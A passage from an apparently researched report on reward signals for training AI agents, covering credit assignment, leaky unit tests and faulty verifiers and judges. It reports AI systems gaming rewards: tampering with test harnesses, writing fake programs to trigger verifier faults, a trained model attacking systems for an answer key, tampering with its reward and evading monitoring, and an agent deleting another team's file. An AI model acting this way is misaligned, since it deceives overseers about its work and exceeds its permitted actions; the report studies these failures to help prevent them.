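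VICT also did well on τ-bench with a different model, Qwen3-8B. It succeeded on 56.6% of retail tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks, compared with 39.1% and 36.0% for GRPO and 51.3% and 40.0% for the next-best method. The 5-point airline lead over the next-best method is only two or three of the 50 tasks. Li and colleagues ran none of the controls on τ-bench.

### What VICT costs and where it abstains

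Each adapter took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. Training took 12–17% longer on ALFWorld and WebShop. That is little work compared with labelling individual steps by hand, but someone has to update the adapter whenever the verifier changes.

| | Checks per task | Abstention rate | Attempts with at least one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 5.8 | 8.1% | 62% |
| WebShop | 6.3 | 11.6% | 57% |
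| τ-bench retail | 9.7 | 14.3% | 53% |
| τ-bench airline | 11.2 | 15.8% | 50% |

Service tasks have more checks, and more of them depend on facts that are hard to tie to a particular action. In retail tasks, VICT most often abstained because evidence that the customer had confirmed a change was missing. In airline tasks, it most often abstained because the adapter couldn't resolve a policy condition. Half of the airline attempts got no correction, so VICT didn't change the GRPO update for those attempts.

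VICT's rules let an adapter expose only facts that the original verifier uses or that are needed to reproduce its score. The τ-bench adapter's confirmation check may not meet this rule. In Li and colleagues' retail example, an agent gets a penalty for changing the database before the customer confirms, but Yao, Shinn and colleagues say the original reward can miss this error. Either the training used a stricter verifier than the published one, or the confirmation check affects an action's credit without affecting the score.

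VICT also abstains when an attempt's GRPO advantage is zero. If all eight attempts fail with the same score, examining the verifier's individual checks therefore adds no signal, even if some attempts passed more checks than others.

VICT is harder to apply when the verifier is a learned judge that gives one overall score, because the judge's code has no separate comparisons for an adapter to expose. A developer can ask the judge to list its criteria, but the criteria may not reproduce the score, and some may not correspond to anything in the logs. Li and colleagues write that extending VICT to LLM judges would require checks grounded in auditable evidence, not just criteria generated by a prompt. VICT is even harder to apply to long tasks with no outcome check, which a later section covers.

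### How many steps a final check can judge

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, question whether developers should try to pick out the important actions in these tasks at all. They define verifier information density as

V_d = k / C,

where C is the number of steps that success depends on and k is the number of those steps whose correctness the verifier exposes. Suppose an agent needs 12 steps to handle a customer's request. Ten of them look up the customer, the orders and the available products, and two change the database. If the verifier can judge only the two changes, V_d is 2/12, or about 0.17.

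A lookup doesn't change the database, so a program that inspects the database can't detect whether the lookup was useful. In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that success takes a chain of 5 to 8 tool calls. In 98% of attempts, all measurable progress occurred in a single turn, so V_d is about 0.12–0.20. The lookups were still essential, because in every successful attempt the final change used order or product numbers from earlier lookups.

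To test how this affects training, they collected one batch of attempts for each random seed and trained copies of Qwen3-14B on it, changing only the reward and how it was spread over the turns. The graded reward is the share of the required database changes that the agent made correctly. After one update, they used a similar measure to score each copy on 19 other tasks.

| Training | Required changes made correctly |
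|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Success-or-failure reward, same advantage for every turn | 48.4% |
| Graded reward, same advantage for every turn | 56.3% |
| Graded reward, credit only for turns that made progress | 51.0% |
| Graded reward, credit only for random turns | 51.3% |

Giving every turn the same credit worked best, and concentrating credit on the turns that made progress worked no better than concentrating it on random turns. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the concentration itself does the harm, because any one turn is only a small part of the chain. The graded reward's advantage over the success-or-failure reward comes mostly from being able to separate attempts in a group where all of them failed. A version with only three reward levels kept 96% of that advantage.

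These results have large uncertainties. The random-turn figure comes from four seeds and the others from five. When Zhou and colleagues retested the same trained models in a new batch, individual scores moved by up to 16 points, so only comparisons within a batch are meaningful. Even then, the 95% interval for the difference between random turns and progress turns runs from −7 to +10 points, so choosing turns well could still have a moderate benefit. The effect of a single update is also weak evidence about a full training run. The success-or-failure reward made the model worse here, but GRPO with such rewards clearly improves agents over hundreds of updates.

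A larger experiment supports the argument about coverage more strongly. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 seeds on BFCL V3, a tool-use benchmark whose verifier checks the state after every turn, and kept the total credit per attempt constant. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points compared with spreading it evenly over all turns. Putting it on about three turns reduced the loss to 1.7 points, and putting it on every tool call eliminated the loss.

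Targeting can still work when the verifier exposes most of the chain. In a small artificial task, Zhou and colleagues found that targeting beat spreading credit evenly once V_d exceeded about 0.8. Puzzles with a solver that can check every move have a similarly high V_d. For service tasks, the language-model expert from the last section, which could see the reference actions, gave similar verdicts.

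### Whether the two papers conflict

Zhou and colleagues' main result is consistent with VICT. Their unsuccessful methods gave all the credit to a few turns. VICT leaves the full GRPO advantage on every action and adds corrections to some, so it keeps the coverage that Zhou and colleagues consider essential. This may also explain why VICT still scored close to the GRPO baseline, rather than well below it, when its links were randomized.

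VICT can also link more of the chain than V_d suggests. A click that reveals a product's material can earn credit because the adapter encodes which facts the verifier will check. Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to verifiers without such information about the goal. In a smaller experiment with four seeds, they did give credit to lookups known to be relevant, but found no reliable benefit.

The papers disagree about whether it matters which actions get the extra credit. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing any claimed benefit from targeting with equally concentrated credit on random turns. VICT's randomized links are close to that test, and the correct links beat them by 14 points on ALFWorld and 16 on WebShop. The simplest explanation that fits both results is that choosing the right actions helps when added to full coverage but can't make up for losing it. However, the studies also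 differ in their tasks and length of training, and nobody has yet run the randomized-link control on service tasks, where final-state verifiers expose the least.

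## Unit tests as rewards for software agents

Developers usually reward a software agent by running tests on the code it has changed. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Like the database comparisons in the last section, it gives an exact pass or fail, regardless of how the agent produced the code. But a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of.

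Consider this function for finding the median of a list:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Suppose three tests check that a function returns 2 as the median of 3, 1, 2, returns 5 as the median of 5 alone, and returns 4 as the median of 7, 9, 1, 4, 4. The function passes all three tests, but it returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4. The correct answer is 2.5, because the median of a list of even length is the average of the two middle numbers. None of the tests uses a list of even length.

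*SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens test suites, distinguishes coverage gaps, where the tests never run some of the changed code, from semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but don't check everything it should do. The tests for the median function run every line of it, so a coverage tool would report 100% despite the mistake.

### Which edit earned the reward

Suppose an agent starts with a median function that doesn't sort the list, and makes three edits: it adds the sorting, adds the averaging for even lengths, and renames a variable. All the tests pass, and GRPO gives every action the same advantage. A developer could look for the edits that mattered by undoing them one at a time and rerunning the tests. Undoing the sorting makes a test fail, but undoing either the averaging or the renaming doesn't. Tests can distinguish a necessary edit from a cosmetic one only if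 at least one test depends on the difference.

Rewarding the share of tests passed doesn't help much either. In the Dask example from the first section, the agent passed all 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the issue, a score of 99.8%. An agent that did nothing would presumably also have passed the 471 and scored 99.6%. Counting only the two tests for the issue would widen the difference to 1/2 against 0, but wouldn't show which edit made the one test pass.

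### Wrong fixes that pass

Much of the evidence on faulty tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It must pass hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that existing features still work. The developers' fix serves as the reference solution.

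*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. A correct patch had to change both escape() and urlize(), which turns web addresses in text into links. The tests check the output of escape() but never run urlize(), so a patch that fixes only escape() passes.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks have such openings. A language model acted as an attacker. It saw the issue, some of the tests and the start of the reference fix, and proposed patches that would pass without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference on the same 6 to 12 inputs and counted a task as hackable if their behaviour differed. The results for 49 tasks depend heavily on the attacker:

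| Attacker | Different on any input | Different on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5% from the audit's first version. Rajan later lowered it to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the attacker's passing patches were the real fix. The second column is the stricter measure, since a patch can differ from the reference on an unusual input and still be a valid solution. The sample covers only two of the 12 projects.

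These rates show how many wrong patches the tests permit, which may be far more than an ordinary agent would submit. Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong in ordinary submissions also vary widely. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests from SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed, or about 20%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), new tests designed to expose differences from the reference rejected 26.8% of passing patches. On DeepSWE, another benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that passed, or 0.9%, while a different audit rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so the 0.9% is a lower bound. Much of the variation probably comes from different definitions of a wrong patch.

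### Correct fixes that fail

Tests can also require something that isn't in the issue. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One suite imports a function named get_annotation, which isn't named in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that wasn't in the description. One task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.

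OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500.

The company's second reason was contamination. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which means they had been trained on those tasks. This compounds the first problem, because a model that has memorized the project's history can supply an unstated function name that a model working only from the issue would have to guess. If such a task provides the training reward, an agent may earn credit for memorizing the fix, while training makes other correct attempts less likely.

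OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The benchmark's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to get wrong solutions past the tests for a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and still succeeded on 23.

### Using a model to repair the tests

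Having a language model write more tests is much cheaper than having engineers write them, but the new tests also need to be checked. Of 105 model-written repair tests that Rajan could evaluate, 61.9% failed on the reference fix. Their faults included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the documented behaviour. Using such tests as a reward would replace false positives with false negatives.

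An LLM judge didn't reliably catch the problem. In one run it marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A more dependable rule is to keep a new test only if the reference solution passes it and the known wrong patch fails it. Rajan used this rule to obtain working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a training dataset.

A test that meets both conditions may still reject a valid alternative to the reference patch. The SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests and found that in 53 of 500 tasks, the tests depended on details of the reference patch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore evaluates a model-written test suite on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue. Rajan reports that only 9.21% of suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

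SWE-Proof instead uses formal specifications, which state what the code must do precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that it does so. A proof can establish that no input violates the specification, whereas tests can only search for one that does. But someone still has to write the right specification because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a proof checker confirms the formal statement but not that it expresses the intended problem.

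### What leaky tests do to training

Some wrong fixes pass the tests and get into training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, was trained on 5,016 attempts whose patches had passed the tests. Rajan took 873 of the patches that differed from the reference patch and ran each against it. In 19.4%, the results differed on a case that the issue described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. Some of these patches checked for the test's inputs and returned prepared answers, while others were just incomplete fixes. In a newer data set from NVIDIA, the share judged wrong was 2.3%. Both figures are well below what the deliberate attacks would suggest, though no person labelled the patches.

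In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether rewarding wrong programs makes a model worse. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same 250 exercises, changing only the tests used for the reward. Each set of tests had five runs of 400 steps.

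The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the extended ones. On new exercises, which Zhang always scored with the extended tests, the models trained on the extended tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. So the leaky original tests mostly inflated the training score.

Programs flagged as false positives made up about 15% of rewarded attempts at both the start and end of training, and the untrained model produced similar errors. On inspection, 48% of the flagged programs were actually wrong. Most of the others were flagged because of faults in the extended tests or disputed conventions. Zhang concludes that training kept selecting errors the model already made, and found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests.

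GRPO helps to explain this, because a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as the correct programs in its group, so the update doesn't favour it over them. But when every passing program in a group is wrong, those programs receive all the positive credit. This happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

The experiment does not rule out some harm. Training improved the models by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The exercises are also much simpler than repairing a large project over many turns. Rajan cites *Arctic-SWE* (2026) as reporting gains from training software agents with strengthened tests.

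### When the policy can change its own tests

The test harness is the program that runs the tests and reports the result. If an agent can alter the harness, it can pass the tests without solving the task. A gap in a test suite lets some wrong programs pass on one task, but tampering with the harness may work on every task in the same environment, so the agent can learn it as a general method.

Tampering earns the most credit when every honest attempt in the group fails. If seven honest attempts fail and one that tampers gets a reward of 1, the tampering attempt has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group of eight. Gupta and Joshi note that agents learn this behaviour most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce.

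In *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa and colleagues, two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stopped improving. Six models were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. In a study by Wu and Tang, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up tampering in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Reducing the advantage of attempts in which the model's internal activations suggested a shortcut lowered tampering to 24.9% and raised the solve rate to 12.0%.

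These outcomes are far worse than Zhang's, even though both kinds of training rewarded wrong code. The difference fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that an error the policy can learn to trigger does more damage than one it merely runs into. It also means developers should block the agent's access to the harness before spending much effort adding missing test cases.

### Evidence from larger models

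Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production training environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat in training. In simulated security evaluations, it also attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The starting checkpoint never carried out such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, so ordinary behavioural tests would probably miss the problem.

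Qi and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerable environments. They think the run plausibly shows what could happen without their usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating, so it doesn't show how often released models behave this way.

Evaluations of released models measure that more directly, though they can't identify which part of training was responsible. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

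The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can vary widely between models from the same developer. Small differences between models are less informative, because a model could average 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario.

Instructions and other agents' behaviour also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on six leading models with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Some agents may have read the instruction as permission to cheat, but it also accurately describes a test-based reward.

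### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

A patch can pass good tests and still be unwelcome because it changes unrelated files or is hard to maintain. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise, its score depends on the remaining criteria, such as readability.

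Several checks address the failures described above. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the bug. Limiting which files and how many lines the agent may change catches some unnecessary edits. An LLM can adapt the reference tests to the names used in a solution, so a correct function with an unexpected name can still pass. Task authors also test the grader with a deliberately wrong solution, which it should reject, and a valid alternative, which it should accept.

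One task requires the agent to write a function that prints warnings and to use it for every existing warning. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so a test of behaviour would pass. The patch failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

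Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they describe this as a reduction in false positives in one place and in all misclassifications in another. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours, and the full set took over 6,000 hours. That effort would be hard to repeat for the thousands of tasks that training typically uses. The LLM that reviews code quality or adapts the tests can also make mistakes, and a policy trained against it could learn to exploit them.

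When the first version of FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October.

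## Mathematics and code with faulty verifiers

In mathematics and short programming exercises, researchers can deliberately damage a working verifier. They train one model with each version of the verifier, then score both models with the working one to measure how much the errors reduce performance.

### What random errors do to the signal

Let f be a verifier's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, and suppose that its errors depend only on whether the answer is right. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − m, and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is

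J = (1 − m) − f = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the average reward over all its attempts is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, which simplifies to f + Jp. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does in its numerator, leaves

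- (1 − m) − (f + Jp) = J(1 − p) for a correct answer
- f − (f + Jp) = −Jp for a wrong answer.

A perfect verifier would give successes 1 − p and failures −p. Random errors therefore multiply both values by J, so the average update keeps its direction as long as J is positive. If both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5. In the group with two successes in eight attempts, each success then averages +0.375 instead of +0.75, and each failure −0.125 instead of −0.25, before division by the standard deviation. The division changes the sizes again but not the signs.

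Although the signal shrinks, the noise around it doesn't. In the earlier illustration, one action raised the chance of success from 50% to 52%, and it took 1,250 attempts with the action and 1,250 without for the effect to equal one standard error. With both error rates at 25%, the observed success rates are 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 50% and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 51%. The gap has halved to 0.01, so the number of attempts becomes

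0.5/0.01² = 5,000.

That is four times as many, and in general the number grows by a factor of about 1/J². Training as a whole may slow down less, because if the average update is half as large, covering the same distance takes roughly twice as many updates.

### Testing the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to predict the course of whole training runs. They treat each problem as a choice among a few ways of answering it and calculate how GRPO shifts probability between them. When J is positive, the wrong ways lose probability until they disappear. When J is zero, there is no systematic shift, and when J is negative, the wrong ways displace the right ones. They also claim that, for any positive J, errors change only the rate of learning and not where it ends up.

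To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
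| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, whether training helped or hurt the model depended on the sign of J. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while training with one that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved it.

The claim about the final result remains untested because 1,410 updates are too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Even in theory, the claim does not hold for training with a KL penalty. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and its accuracy at that point is lower when J is smaller.

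False positives harmed training more than false negatives at the same J. One possible explanation is that this model was usually wrong. For a problem it solves 12.8% of the time, a 70% false-positive rate means only 17% of the rewarded programs are correct. With false negatives alone, every rewarded program is correct, though fewer programs are rewarded. Rad and colleagues suggest that the result supports their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas imply the opposite, that errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The formulas apply once most answers are right, and this model never came close to that point.

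In other experiments, models differed in how well they tolerated random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

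How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. In another study they cite, reversing whole groups did little harm up to a rate of 15%, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Unanimous groups probably explain part of this. If all eight attempts fail and the verifier reverses all eight verdicts, the rewards are still equal and produce no update. If it reverses one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 even though it failed. In the Sokoban test, where the faulty labels also decided which moves VPR played, random flips did even more damage.

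### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers rarely err at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors triggered by a feature of the answer, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program supplied the correct answers, so they could introduce one fault at a time and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps using DAPO, with four attempts per question.

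| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
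| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "python" fault, the models learned to write a short program and invent its output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. In one example, the model gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, which is actually 79.637. With "Certainly", they put the word at the front and mostly still did the arithmetic properly.

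A small example shows how GRPO makes fake programs more common. Suppose one of four attempts writes a fake program and gets the sum wrong, another solves it correctly without one, and two genuine attempts fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the fake program and the correct solution both get an advantage of +1. But early in training, a genuine attempt succeeds only about one time in five, while a fake program earns the reward every time. The policy therefore shifts towards fake programs, and once every attempt in a group contains one, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. By then the verifier accepts everything, so J has fallen to zero.

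To predict which faults will do this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all outputs that contain the trigger, compute each one's advantage using the true rewards, and average the results. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

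| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases are about equally associated with bad work, but only the common one caused a collapse. The model learned to earn its reward by repeating the prompt, which contains "reason step by". When a harmful phrase is rare, most groups don't contain it and receive correct rewards, so training can remove the phrase before it becomes common. Phrases that accompany good work limited the model's improvement without causing a collapse, because the verifier stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones once the phrase appeared everywhere.

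This is why an error rate measured before training can be misleading. A verifier that accepted every output containing "reason step by" started with a false-positive rate of roughly 13% and a J of about 0.87, a level at which random errors would barely matter. A verifier that rejected every answer written in English started with a false-negative rate near 100%, yet it only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

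A verifier with a lower error rate can produce worse models. One verifier accepted wrong answers just above or just below the correct one, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, apparently because its errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

Whether a fault is dangerous also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most versions of the approximate-answer rule, which the other models had survived. Faults are also safer when they fire only half the time. When the "python" fault did so, the models stopped exploiting it and ended close to the error-free result.

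The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the faults were artificial and more blatant than most real ones. Zhang studied naturally faulty programming tests that missed some errors, and the policy didn't learn to produce more of those errors.

### Rules mostly reject, judges mostly accept

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of verifiers that developers use in mathematics. A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. On answers from a strong model, more than 99% of the answers that three popular rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. But the verifiers recognised only about 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on the hardest dataset. Typical failures involve differences in units or notation, such as "3 hours" against "180 minutes".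 The share of correct answers recognised falls as models improve, because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have answers that are harder to match.

A rule's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests verifiers by rewriting the reference answer in a mathematically identical form, so any rejection is a mistake and no person or stronger model has to judge it. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. They also found a rule that wrongly accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

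Learned verifiers can recognise unfamiliar formats, but they accept wrong answers more often than rule-based ones do. In a comparison on MATH-500 cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

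One compromise is to apply the rule first and have a model check only the answers that the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues tried this when training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Adding a small general-purpose model as the second check raised the best checkpoint's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. It now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it worked worse as a reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while true accuracy, as graded independently by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 55.6%, hardly better than the rule alone.

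Rewards from another verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout training. This verifier gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning makes a verifier vulnerable because text in the answer can steer that reasoning. However, they compared only a few verifiers, which also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

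The general-purpose model that had worked well could also be fooled. In a separate test, it accepted empty symbols such as "{" in 23.6% of cases. The policy didn't learn to exploit this during training, but it might have if it had been stronger or trained for longer.

### Judges that approve an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem when a training run collapsed. They gave their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, typically just openers like "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

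They then gave a range of judges ten empty responses of this kind, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human-checked labels.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
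| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is almost useless for predicting this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 score within a point of each other on VerifyBench, but one accepts empty responses more than five times as often as the other. All of these models are at least a year old, so the rates don't describe current judges, but current judges still need to be tested for the problem.

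A judge's false-positive rate depends heavily on its prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its false-positive rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge that sees the question may solve it and then grade its own solution. The prompt may also partly explain why most of Huang and colleagues' attacks on the same model succeeded only about 1% of the time or less. A false-positive rate therefore applies only to a particular judge with a particular prompt. Asking judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable defence. It lowered the average false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

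### A process reward model as the only reward

Process reward models are learned verifiers that score each step of a solution. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested replacing the answer check with these scores. They multiplied the step scores from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and used the product as the reward for the whole solution.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way answered 31.2% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 71.1% for the same model trained with GRPO and an answer check. The two figures come from separate training runs, although a table by Gupta and Joshi may suggest that one model fell from 71% to 31%. At 7 billion parameters, the difference almost disappeared, with 92.0% against 92.3%.

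The small model had learned to write solutions that scored well with the process reward model used in training, even when they were wrong. On a set of hard problems, where only about 2% of its answers were correct, that reward model gave it an average score of 0.51, while a different process reward model gave the same solutions 0.03. The solutions were neatly divided into numbered steps that each looked plausible, but the final answer was wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a related experiment in which rephrasing the solutions removed 43% of the reward gained from a process reward model, so much of that gain had come from style.

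VeriGate keeps the process reward model but uses its step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. If a group has both right and wrong attempts, training uses ordinary GRPO with the answer check. VeriGate converts the step scores into credit the same way as the process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the questions in the MATH training set.

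The restriction matters more than the finer credit. Adding it to the simple product of step scores brought GSM8K accuracy back up from 31.2% to 71.0%, and the complete method reached 72.1%. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the larger one. These are averages of relative gains, and much of the 20% comes from one benchmark. The average scores over six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

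### Remedies and what they have been tested on

If a verifier's error rates are known, replacing each observed reward r with (r − f)/J corrects the average reward to exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With both error rates at 25%, an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.5.

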